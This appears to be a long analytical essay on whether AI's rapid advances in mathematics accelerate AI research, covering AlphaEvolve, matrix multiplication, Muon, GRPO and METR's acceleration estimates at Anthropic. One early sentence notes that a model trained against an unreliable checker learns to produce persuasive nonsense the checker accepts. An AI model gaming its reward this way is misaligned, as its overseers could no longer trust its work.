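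AI has advanced faster in mathematics than Hilton expected. He called vastly superhuman mathematical AI a serious possibility within four to eight years. Little more than a year later, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He published a formal Lean proof the same day, in an archive of 17 million lines, according to Pagel's *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (2026). The proof does not quite meet Hilton's definition of vastly superhuman, which requires AI to settle within hours almost any problem within human reach.

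The order Hilton predicted has held so far. In July 2026 the best system still failed most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* includes among its main evidence OpenAI's mathematical breakthrough, AI's continuing struggle to run a business, and very rapid growth in AI revenue. The revenue growth weakens another of Hilton's arguments, that even if AI companies' revenue grew tenfold every four years, it would reach only about 1% of the world economy by 2033. It is too early to tell whether the gap between mathematics and office work will last for years, as he thought it might. His forecast deliberately left out the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which could close the gap sooner.

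The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that formal translation might not be necessary. He guessed that the olympiad models of 2025 had depended on AI that could reliably check proofs in ordinary language. If so, the same approach might also bring quick progress in other fields where checking is fairly easy, including much of software engineering. The checker has to be very reliable, because a model in training learns to produce whatever the checker accepts, even if that is persuasive nonsense.

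Hilton agreed that formal proofs had probably not produced the olympiad results. But he thought training still relied on known answers or reference solutions, which are not available for problems beyond human ability. He expected AI to improve about as fast at easily checked software tasks as at mathematics, and more slowly at vaguer tasks.

Greenblatt was right that the olympiad models did not depend on formal proofs in the contest, since both companies' models worked in ordinary language. How the companies graded proofs during training is less clear. Hsu told Scientific American in *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025) that the project involved grading work with no single right answer, and that OpenAI was already applying this beyond mathematics. In the same interview, Wei pointed out that people can agree more easily on whether a proof is correct than on whether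 a poem is good. Grading proofs is therefore only a first step towards grading work on which experts disagree.

Outside mathematics and software, AI checkers are still unreliable. For example, a model trained on scores from the AI judge that overrated work on the Remote Labor Index would often earn rewards for work that a client would reject. For now, this supports Hilton's expectation that AI performance on vaguer tasks would lag.

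### Uneven even within mathematics

The mathematician Daniel Litt, of the University of Toronto, expects AI to remain better at some kinds of mathematics than at others. In late 2025 he told Epoch AI that models were better than he was at proving certain inequalities, where it helps to write code and try examples. But in algebraic geometry, they mostly searched the literature for something close to the answer and added one or two steps of reasoning. AlphaProof's results had also varied by field. With its largest computing budget, it solved 76% of past olympiad problems in number theory and 73% in algebra, but only 20% in combinatorics.

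Litt thinks of a model as one mathematician, with its own strengths and weaknesses. On this view, even if an AI could regularly write papers for the best journals, people would still do better in some areas. Like the critics of FrontierMath's tiers, he also thinks a model's wide knowledge makes hard problems easier for it, because it can recall intermediate results that a person would have to guess and then prove.

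Epoch AI found some support for this when it tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on FrontierMath, whose problems are rated for background knowledge, length of execution and creativity. The model did worse on problems that required more background or longer execution, but its scores did not correlate with the creativity rating. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, which Google commissioned, concluded that the model showed limited creativity. The lack of correlation probably means that the problems people rated as creative did not require much creativity from a model with so much knowledge, rather than that the model was very creative.

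Litt greatly underestimated how fast AI would improve. He predicted that, over the next ten years, AI would solve none of the Millennium Prize problems autonomously and there was a 15% chance that anyone would prove the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem within a year. Alpöge then proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in November 2026, so that proof was not autonomous.

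Litt's reasoning may explain his mistake. He argued that mathematical research takes the same things as other valuable work, namely creativity, learning and months of sustained effort, and he thought AI would have to master these in general before it became very good at mathematics. If that were right, AI should have improved at office work about as fast as at mathematics. But AI may have avoided this requirement in mathematics by making many attempts. When failed attempts do no harm and a computer can recognise success, thousands of agents working for a few days can sometimes replace one person thinking for years, though this would not work for running a company.

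His prediction of uneven ability has held up better, though particular weaknesses have not lasted long. In August 2026, days after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems, Gowers (2026) wrote in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that AI was still not better than all people at every aspect of mathematics. If it were, he reasoned, its speed would have produced many more results. He also noticed that nearly all its most famous successes were counterexamples, objects that break a supposed rule, rather than proofs that a rule always holds. Looking for a counterexample is often more like a game, because one suitable object is enough.

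Within two months OpenAI released 372 papers of further results at once, according to *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). AI also proved the Unique Games Conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis that autumn, so its strength was no longer mainly in counterexamples.

AI is still better at some parts of a mathematician's job than at others. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, dynomight (2026) estimates being about 50% more productive at mathematics with AI, although AI can often do in minutes what used to take hours. The job also includes thinking of theorems, writing them down and reorganising the argument until it is clear, and AI remains bad at some of these. If AI did a third of the work instantly and left the rest unchanged, productivity would rise by 50%. Even if AI took over the other parts too, a mathematician who wanted to understand the results would still need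 time to study them.

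## How could better mathematics speed up AI research?

Better mathematics could help AI research by producing new training algorithms, explaining how neural networks learn, giving researchers a cheap way to test training methods, or making AI systems easier to verify. Testing training methods on mathematics has probably helped most so far, and it did not require AI that could do research mathematics. New algorithms have brought modest savings, mostly through better programming.

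*A prediction on AI and mathematics* argues that AI should surpass people in pure mathematics first, because a computer can practise it almost without limit. It also predicts that mathematical ability will generalise far, which would soon make the same systems superhuman at applied subjects, including machine learning. They would then find better network designs and training procedures very quickly. They would still need some experiments, but each would reveal more than one designed by people.

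Training models on mathematics alone improved their other abilities much less than this argument requires. But mathematics could still speed up AI research if the theorems, or the work of teaching models to prove them, were useful.

### How AlphaEvolve shortened Gemini's training

Multiplying matrices (grids of numbers) takes up most of a language model's running time (Zhu, Cao and colleagues, 2026, *FalconGEMM*), so it is an obvious thing to try to speed up.

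AlphaEvolve, the Google system that Terence Tao and his colleagues tried on 67 mathematics problems, has also worked on matrix multiplication. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how it keeps a population of programs. A language model alters some of the better ones, and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores the new versions. The cycle then repeats with the improved population.

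AlphaEvolve changed how Gemini's software divides a large matrix multiplication into smaller ones. A matrix with 16,384 rows and columns takes up about 540 megabytes at two bytes per number. That is too much for the small, fast memory next to a chip's arithmetic circuits, so the software has to process the matrix in pieces. The pieces must be small enough to fit, but if they are too small, the chip fetches the same numbers repeatedly. AlphaEvolve found a better way to choose the pieces, but the chip still did the same multiplications.

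According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), this made the routine 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. These figures imply that the routine had taken up only about 5% of the training time, so speeding it up further could never have saved more than that. AlphaEvolve also recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity by assigning jobs to machines more efficiently. The saving in researchers' time may matter as much, because optimising a routine like this used to take experts weeks and AlphaEvolve reduced it to days of automated experiments.

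Some later users gained more. According to daily.dev, the payments company Klarna doubled its training speed for a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. Klarna's software probably had more room for improvement because experts had worked on it less than on Google's.

When Google announced AlphaEvolve, some people wondered if AI had begun to improve itself, because the system had sped up the training of the models it runs on. *Like Chess and Go, All of Math Is About To Fall*, written seven months later by one of those people, said the suggestion looked "a bit over-bullish" so far. It would take 69 successive savings of 1% to halve the training time.

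Mathematics scores would not have predicted AlphaEvolve's success. Two months after its announcement, the best model still failed nearly all the problems in FrontierMath Tier 4. AlphaEvolve needed models that could write good programs, and a quick, reliable way to measure how fast each program ran.

Other AI systems have also sped up matrix multiplication by writing faster code. *CUDA-L2* (2025) describes a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write multiplication routines for an NVIDIA chip. Its routines were 11.4% faster than those from NVIDIA's self-tuning library and 22.0% faster than the standard command in PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building neural networks.

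### What is a smaller exponent worth?

Mathematics can also reduce the number of multiplications. The schoolbook method for multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices uses *n* multiplications for each of the *n*² entries of the answer, or *n*³ in total. In 1969 Volker Strassen divided each matrix into four blocks and found a way to multiply the matrices with seven block multiplications instead of eight, though with more additions. Using the same method for each block multiplication, and so on for smaller blocks, reduces the total to about *n*<sup>2.81</sup>.

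The exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest power of *n* that the number of steps needed to multiply two *n* × *n* matrices can approach as *n* grows. OpenAI reached an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, in October 2026 and proved in November that no method can do better. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2 (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*).

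On paper, the savings are spectacular. These are the figures for *n* = 16,384, the width of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, if every method had the same hidden constant:

| Method | Exponent | Saving over the schoolbook method | In practical use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoolbook | 3 | None | Yes |
| Strassen (1969) | 2.81 | 6.5 times | Yes, for a few rounds of splitting |
| Best before OpenAI's results | 2.371 | About 450 times | No |
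| OpenAI (2026) | 2.25 | About 1,450 times | No |

The last saving is *n*³/*n*<sup>2.25</sup> = *n*<sup>0.75</sup>. The schoolbook method needs 4.4 trillion multiplications, while *n*<sup>2.25</sup> is only about 3 billion.

But an exponent describes only how fast the work grows. A method with exponent 2.25 takes about *K* × *n*<sup>2.25</sup> operations, where *K* is a constant. It beats the schoolbook method only if *K* is smaller than *n*<sup>0.75</sup>, which is about 1,450 in this example. If *K* were a million, the method would be better only for matrices with more than 100 million rows, and storing one such matrix would take at least 20 petabytes.

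OpenAI's proof that 2.25 is achievable did not construct an algorithm. Four weeks later, Pass (2026) constructed one in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, with extensive help from OpenAI's Codex. He calls it "galactic" because its hidden constants are enormous.

Pass's construction shows why. Its basic step uses *c* multiplications of polynomials to obtain *c* + 2 products, but it makes some of the inputs longer, which cancels much of the gain unless *c* is large. By his formula, *c* must be at least 10 to beat the old exponent of 2.371, and with *c* = 10 the step saves only a factor of 1.2. Pass increases the saving by repeating the step in many variables. With 20 variables, the saving could reach a factor of about 38 (1.2<sup>20</sup>) before other losses, but the method would then have to compute about 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> (12<sup>20</sup>) products at once.

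The earlier record-breaking methods were no more practical. The researchers behind them analysed the methods but didn't run them. "We never run the method," one told Quanta Magazine in *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024). *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (2026), which lowered the exponent from that line of work by less than 0.00002, acknowledges that the exponent alone does not show how large the matrices must be before the method saves time.

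Maier expects the 9/4 result to change nothing in practical computing. But OpenAI also proved that multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices always takes at least *n*<sup>9/4</sup>/2 multiplications or divisions, which limits how much future algorithms could improve. For *n* = 16,384, the minimum is about 1.5 billion.

### Fast multiplication on real chips

Strassen's method and its relatives save time in practice, though much less than their exponents suggest. They combine blocks of the matrices before multiplying them and combine the products afterwards. Zhu and colleagues explain that moving these intermediate results to and from memory can take as long as the avoided multiplications would have. Their software reduces this data movement by merging several of the steps, and chooses the best method for each matrix shape and chip.

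It beat standard libraries by 8–18%. For three AI models, including DeepSeek-R1, it sped up the stage in which the model reads its input by an average of 11–18%. If a training run spent 80% of its time on matrix multiplication and that became 15% faster, the whole run would take about 10% less time. Google announced a saving of 1%, so it would value one of 10%.

Gains can be larger on other hardware. In *Fast matrix multiplication*, Sidebottom (2026) multiplied matrices with 13,824 rows on an Apple processor 1.7 times as fast as Apple's own routine in 32-bit arithmetic and 1.9 times as fast in 64-bit. Large AI models usually train with 16-bit or shorter numbers on very different chips, so these speedups may not apply to them.

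One of the methods Sidebottom tested came from AI mathematics. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than two rounds of Strassen's method require, and mathematicians then adapted it to ordinary numbers. On the larger matrices, Sidebottom's best combinations relied mainly on an older method for blocks of other shapes, and ran 5–16% faster than the best combination that used the 48-multiplication method alone.

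Scores on a research mathematics benchmark might have predicted that AI could settle the exponent, because that was a precise question with a provable answer, but not that a training run would get faster. The practical gains depended on memory traffic, rounding errors and the layout of particular chips, which benchmarks like FrontierMath do not test.

### Ryu's theorem about Nesterov's method

Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its error, so theorems about optimisation seem more likely to help. The simplest method, gradient descent, repeatedly takes a step downhill. In 1983 Yurii Nesterov improved it by adding momentum:

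*y*<sub>*k*</sub> = *x*<sub>*k*</sub> + ((*k* − 1)/(*k* + 2)) (*x*<sub>*k*</sub> − *x*<sub>*k*−1</sub>)

*x*<sub>*k*+1</sub> = *y*<sub>*k*</sub> − *s*∇*f*(*y*<sub>*k*</sub>)

The first line moves a little further in the direction of the previous step, and the second takes a downhill step of size *s* from there. On a smooth, bowl-shaped function, the remaining height above the minimum shrinks in proportion to 1/*k*², where *k* is the number of steps, compared with 1/*k* for gradient descent.

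That guarantee is only about height. If the bowl has a flat bottom, the guarantee still allows the method to keep moving across it without ever settling on one point. With ChatGPT's help, Ernest Ryu answered the 42-year-old question of whether this could happen by showing that the method does settle. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI* reports that he had spent more than 40 hours on the question without AI and got nowhere before his 12 hours with ChatGPT.

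This mathematics is closely tied to AI training, and AI clearly sped it up. But the theorem confirms that an existing method behaves well and doesn't change any of its steps, so it doesn't make any program run faster. It also assumes a bowl-shaped function, while the error of a neural network has a far more complicated shape. To help with training, a theorem would have to point to a better method or save researchers from testing a worse one.

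### Could theory replace trial and error?

Developers choose most training settings by trying them out, usually on small models first. One reader of *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* commented that a superhuman mathematician could help build a theory of deep learning and move the field "from brute-force experimentation to principled design". No complete theory exists, but people have worked out parts of one. Two of these parts show how much theory can contribute.

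Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues worked out how to carry settings from small models to large ones. One important setting is the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. In a layer of width *n*, each unit adds up *n* inputs, each multiplied by a weight. The widely used Adam optimiser changes every weight by roughly the learning rate *η*. These changes tend to push the sum in the same direction, so it moves by an amount proportional to *ηn*. If the layer becomes 16 times as wide, the same learning rate has 16 times the effect and training may become unstable, so *η* must be made 16 times smaller to compensate.

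With a full set of such rules, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used its settings to train one with 6.7 billion. The larger model did better than the published results for the GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning took only 7% as much computing as the training. Without the rules, they would have had to tune the large model directly or guess.

The other example is Muon, an optimiser that Keller Jordan and collaborators introduced in 2024. The proposed update to a layer's weights is a matrix made up of separate directions, each with its own strength. A few directions usually dominate. Muon makes the strengths nearly equal, so the network also learns from the weak directions.

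Computing the strengths exactly would be slow, so Muon applies this polynomial to all of them five times:

*p*(*x*) = 3.4445*x* − 4.7750*x*³ + 2.0315*x*⁵

A direction with strength 0.01 goes to 0.034, 0.12, 0.40, 1.09 and finally 0.70. A direction that starts at 1 also ends at about 0.70. In exact theory, every strength would end at 1. Jordan chose these coefficients by experiment because they are fast, and found that the inexact result did no harm.

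In 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot reported that Muon needed only about half as much computing as AdamW, a standard version of Adam, to reach the same performance. Kaiyue Wen and colleagues at Stanford found a much smaller advantage after tuning the rival methods carefully. Optimisers like Muon were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Even a 1.1-fold speedup would save a large developer a lot of money, but researchers had to run many experiments to find out which figure to believe.

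In both cases theory suggested something worth trying, and experiments showed whether it worked. AI that was better at theory could supply more good ideas or explain a failed experiment sooner. It would remove the need for experiments only if the theory accurately predicted how large networks behave.

A mathematics benchmark would only weakly predict this benefit. A good undergraduate could follow the mathematics in Muon, and models could solve undergraduate problems long before they reached research level. The harder part was realising that unequal strengths might be slowing training down, and benchmarks don't test that kind of insight because their questions already supply it.

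### GRPO, from a mathematics model to DeepSeek-R1

Researchers can also use mathematics to develop training methods that work outside mathematics. The best-documented example is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in February 2024 with DeepSeekMath, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters.

In reinforcement learning, the algorithm has to judge whether an attempt went better or worse than expected. The usual method trains a second network, called a critic, to predict the reward. The critic is often as large as the model itself, so it uses a lot of memory and computing. GRPO does without one. The model answers each question several times, and the average reward of the group serves as the expectation. Attempt *i* receives the score

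*A*<sub>*i*</sub> = (*r*<sub>*i*</sub> − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

where *r*<sub>*i*</sub> is its reward. Suppose the model makes four attempts and one is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation 0.43. The right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, and training strengthens or weakens each answer accordingly. If all four attempts are right, or all four wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. GRPO therefore works best with problems that the model can solve some of the time.

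To avoid learning too much from one lucky answer, GRPO limits each update. For every token it maximises

min(*ρA*, clip(*ρ*, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*) *A*)

where *ρ* is the token's new probability divided by its old one, and "clip" keeps *ρ* within the given range. Once a token in a good answer has become more likely by a factor of 1 + *ε*, the update gains nothing from raising it further. A separate penalty discourages the model from drifting far from its starting point.

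DeepSeek trained a model on about 144,000 school and contest math questions. The model attempted each question 64 times, and a second neural network judged the answers. The model's score rose from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH and from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K.

In January 2025 DeepSeek applied GRPO to a general model with 671 billion parameters. Simple rules replaced the neural judge and rewarded a correct final answer and the right format. The model, called DeepSeek-R1-Zero, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% on AIME 2024 during training. Its answers grew longer, and it began to recheck its own work without having seen examples of that. DeepSeek-R1 followed, after further training that also covered programming, science and general requests. Many later experiments on transfer from mathematics, including the one with random rewards, used GRPO or a close variant.

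In "Superhuman math AI", Jacob Hilton says that AI companies have prioritized mathematics probably mainly because progress was achievable and because the work brings general discoveries about machine learning, prestige and publicity. He adds that work on other AI abilities brings much the same benefits.

GRPO's history supports both parts of that view. Researchers developed the method on a small mathematics model, and it helped produce a leading general one. But they could probably have developed it on programming problems with automatic tests instead, although running programs takes more effort than comparing numbers. GRPO was also not essential. Open-Reasoner-Zero, the mathematics specialist in the Guru comparison, improved greatly using the older method and a critic. Answers that a computer could check probably mattered more than the choice of algorithm.

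Long proofs may now play a similar role for tasks that take days. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI measures progress by how long a model can sustain a person's line of thought. In The Decoder, he says this rose from minutes to days or even a week in the two years to 2026. OpenAI wants to build an automated researcher that can work alone over long periods. Training on long proofs could help show which methods keep a model on course, because a finished proof can be judged more clearly than most research projects.

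In this kind of research, people learn by experimenting on the model. DeepSeekMath's 7-billion-parameter model, for example, did not help to design DeepSeek-R1. When a mathematics score rises, developers learn that a training method works, at least on problems with checkable answers. They already have that benefit by the time they publish the score, so the score does not predict how much the new model will speed up their later work.

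### Alignment theory and verified software

Mathematics might also help make AI systems that reliably do what their developers intend. Hilton, who works on the theory of this problem, says AI is already helping with the mathematics. He expects stronger systems to speed up the mathematical parts considerably, but thinks philosophical obstacles may remain.

His own organisation, the Alignment Research Center, faces such an obstacle. It studies how to estimate the chance that a model will do something harmful so rarely that testing would never reveal it. Mathematicians often make similar estimates by treating events as independent until they find a reason not to. For example, they can estimate how many pairs of primes below a given number differ by two, although nobody has proved that there are infinitely many such pairs. The Center wants a general procedure for reasoning like this about neural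 networks. Part of the difficulty is defining what makes such an estimate good, and an AI that proves theorems can't contribute fully until someone supplies that definition.

Formal verification is further along. It means proving, in Lean or a similar language, that a program does exactly what its specification requires. In 2009, researchers in Australia proved this for seL4, the core of an operating system. The program had 8,700 lines, and the proof took about 200,000 lines and roughly 20 person-years of work. Few companies would pay for that, but AI has now written much longer formal proofs, so labour may soon no longer be the main barrier.

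Another of Hilton's readers argued that a superhuman mathematician would almost by definition be a superhuman programmer. In some formal languages, a proof that something exists contains a method for producing it. For example, a proof that every list can be put in order contains a way to sort a list. The argument is right about programs with a complete specification, although a program obtained from a proof may be slow. A large part of a programmer's job is deciding what the program should do, and the proof doesn't help with that.

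Automatic verification could speed up AI development by making AI's work easier to check. AlphaEvolve proposed removing unnecessary parts from a circuit that multiplies matrices, and Google's engineers had to verify that the new circuit would still work correctly before including it in an upcoming AI chip. With more automatic proofs of correctness, developers could accept many changes that they now have to review by hand. A neural network is much harder to verify, because nobody can write an exact specification for behaviour such as being honest.

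If a mathematics benchmark requires formal proofs, its scores should predict how well a model can help produce verified software better than they predict any other possible benefit to AI research. A model that does well on ArXivLean has shown much of the skill this work needs. A high score on a test of final answers is weaker evidence, because the models that are best at finding answers are not always the best at writing proofs in Lean.

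## What limits AI research, and does mathematical ability relieve it?

AI research seems to depend most on computing power for experiments and on judgement about which experiments to run, and mathematical ability has so far helped little with either. Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as they had before. AI was probably the main reason, but most of its visible help was with writing code.

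### The parts of a research project

Developing and testing Muon, an optimiser that evens out the strength of each update across different directions, involved every part of AI research. Keller Jordan and his collaborators had to suspect that uneven updates were slowing training, derive a polynomial to even them out, write fast code to apply it, and train models with and without Muon. Even then the results were hard to interpret, and researchers at Moonshot and Stanford reached very different estimates of the benefit.

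Mathematical ability is central to only one of these parts:

| Part of the work | What it needs most | What better mathematics adds |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an idea | Research taste | Little, unless the idea comes from theory |
| Deriving the method | Mathematical skill | A great deal |
| Writing the code | Programming skill | Something, for new algorithms |
| Running experiments | Computing power | A saving, if theory makes an experiment unnecessary |
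| Reading the results | Judgement and statistics | Something, for the statistics |

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how the company's researchers work with coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs. The researchers use them all day, contribute code faster and run more experiments. People still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale a system up. OpenAI expected overall progress to rise less than coding speed and the number of experiments, because research has many potential bottlenecks.

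The agents' abilities are also uneven. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), by November they could finish 46% of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the software that runs a finished model. Mathematics probably doesn't explain this gap, because checking a training run mostly requires knowing what a healthy one looks like, while writing inference code requires detailed knowledge of chips and of a large existing program.

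### How much would faster mathematics help?

Suppose mathematics takes up a share *s* of researchers' time and AI makes that part *k* times as fast. Researchers as a whole then work faster by a factor of

labour speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

If *s* is 10% and mathematics becomes instant, the other 90% of the work takes as long as before, so the speed-up is 1/0.9, or 1.11. Research also needs computing power. If labour and computing power count equally, then

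progress = √(labour × computing power)

and progress rises by only about 5%. The 10% is an illustration, not a measurement, but a larger share gives the same kind of result:

| Share of researchers' time that AI speeds up | Labour speed-up if that part goes 10 times as fast | Labour speed-up if that part becomes instant | Progress if that part becomes instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.05 |
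| 50% | 1.82 | 2.00 | 1.41 |
| 90% | 5.26 | 10.00 | 3.16 |

The formula somewhat understates the gain, because it holds researchers' mix of work fixed. If mathematics took very little time, they might work out some theory before every experiment. Economists often allow for such shifts with a Cobb-Douglas model, in which the labour speed-up is *k*<sup>*s*</sup>. If mathematics were ten times as fast, labour would then speed up by a factor of 10<sup>0.1</sup>, or 1.26, and progress by a factor of 1.12. That is more than twice the gain under a fixed mix of work, but still small.

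Mathematics would matter more if AI had already sped up everything else. Suppose mathematics is 10% of the work and AI makes the rest ten times as fast. A job that took 100 hours now takes 19, and mathematics accounts for 10 of them. Making mathematics ten times as fast too would reduce the job to 10 hours, nearly doubling researchers' speed. A company whose agents already write its code and run its experiments could gain a lot from mathematical ability that would have made little difference a few years earlier.

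Theory could also save computing power, which the 5% figure leaves out. Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues used theoretical rules to tune a small model and reuse its settings on a large one, so they didn't have to tune the large one directly. If better theory made every experiment twice as informative, that would be like doubling the computing power, and progress would rise by a factor of √2, or about 1.41. Mathematics could help much more by replacing experiments than by saving researchers' time, although deep learning theory has rarely been accurate enough to replace experiments.

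### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research comes from METR, the evaluation organisation that ran the trials with programmers. Anthropic let METR examine its internal data between 12 August and 29 October 2026. METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who held about fifteen interviews and studied benchmark results, training compute, headcount and AI usage, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

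METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

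Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that this lower figure may mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

Unreleased models also affect the result. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. A month later, an Anthropic article mentioned an internal model with an AECI of 186.3, while the best public model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 179.4 (Lifland, 2026, *Seth Lifland's Shortform*). At the recent pace of about 29 points a year, that gap equals nearly three months of progress, so the public may not notice a change in pace until well after it happens.

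METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR thought other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. If the 80% figure is right, AI raised the pace of progress by a factor of about 1.7, and other causes brought it to 1.9.

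Outsiders cannot check how METR arrived at the 80%. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have ended the argument. METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

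Anthropic's own statements had been more cautious. Its public report in August described a considerable speed-up from AI, though less than twofold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate of just under two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

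### Could something else explain the doubling?

The blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024. Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models trained with this method. No one credited coding agents for that speedup, because the agents were not yet good enough. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024 but a similar one in late 2025.

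This fits METR's view that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025, but it fits less well with its judgement that AI explained most of the acceleration by October 2026. The reasons for that judgement are redacted. Mathematics would have a role in nostalgebraist's explanation too, because it is one of the main subjects that reasoning models are trained on. The gain would come from people training models on mathematics rather than from models doing mathematics for researchers.

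Much of the change may instead have come in one step. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) had Claude redraw METR's graph in several ways. The data also fitted a jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, its largest family of models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace. A one-off jump would not recur, so future progress would be slower than a doubling suggests, though still substantially faster than before.

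Measuring models before reinforcement learning would help to separate these explanations. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presents Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text at the end of pretraining. OpenAI had published its own record the month before. Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining and does not affect this loss, so if the loss began to fall faster in late 2025, better reinforcement learning could not be the whole explanation. But a faster fall would not show whether AI or people had found the improvements.

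### Why doubled progress could mean tenfold researchers

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers far more than twice as fast. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her argument depends on how much progress relies on things other than researchers' work.

AI capabilities depend on training compute and on software, meaning better algorithms and network designs. If training compute grows no faster than before, software has to supply all the acceleration. Suppose the two had contributed equally, one unit each per year. Doubling total progress would take four units a year, and compute would still supply one, so software would have to supply three. Cotra estimates that software progress must have become about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow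 for uncertainty.

Researchers' labour is only part of what produces better software, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power count equally, the pace of software progress grows with the square root of labour. Making progress two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times as much labour.

Cotra then allows for ideas becoming harder to find. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so researchers need a growing speed-up just to keep the new pace. She estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that after several months they would need a speed-up of roughly tenfold. She compares this to a researcher living through ten days for each day outside, which would be worth more than having ten times as many staff. Anthropic staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12.

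Because the argument squares a ratio, small changes at the start make a large difference at the end. This table repeats her steps with different starting figures, assuming that software and training compute used to contribute equally, and leaves out the allowance for harder ideas:

| Measured acceleration | Share due to AI | Software progress needed | Labour speed-up needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 100% | 3.0 times as fast | 9 times |
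| 1.9 | 80% | 2.4 times as fast | 6 times |
| 1.4 | 80% | 1.6 times as fast | 2.7 times |

METR's own figures support a speed-up of anywhere from under threefold to nearly tenfold. Mathematics can't be the main cause at the upper end, because AI would have to be helping with almost everything researchers do. With the mix of work unchanged, a tenfold speed-up is impossible if even 11% of that work takes as long as it used to.

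### Kwa's estimate from lines of code

Kwa (2026), also of METR, worked in the opposite direction, from what researchers produce to how much faster they must be. Anthropic had reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that coding had taken half of their time and that AI did not speed up anything else. In a Cobb-Douglas model, the researcher speed-up is then

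*U* = *M*<sup>*β*</sup> = 8<sup>0.5</sup> = 2.83

where *M* is the increase in code and *β* is the share of time that coding used to take.

This model fixes how easily researchers can replace other work with code. To relax the assumption, Kwa used a more general model with a number *σ*, which is low if code is useless without other work, as a left shoe is without a right one, and high if one can replace the other:

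*U* = [*βg*<sup>*σ*−1</sup> + (1 − *β*)]<sup>1/(*σ*−1)</sup>, with *M* = *g*<sup>*σ*</sup>/*U*<sup>*σ*−1</sup>

Here *g* is how many times as much code a researcher writes per hour. The answer hardly depends on *σ*:

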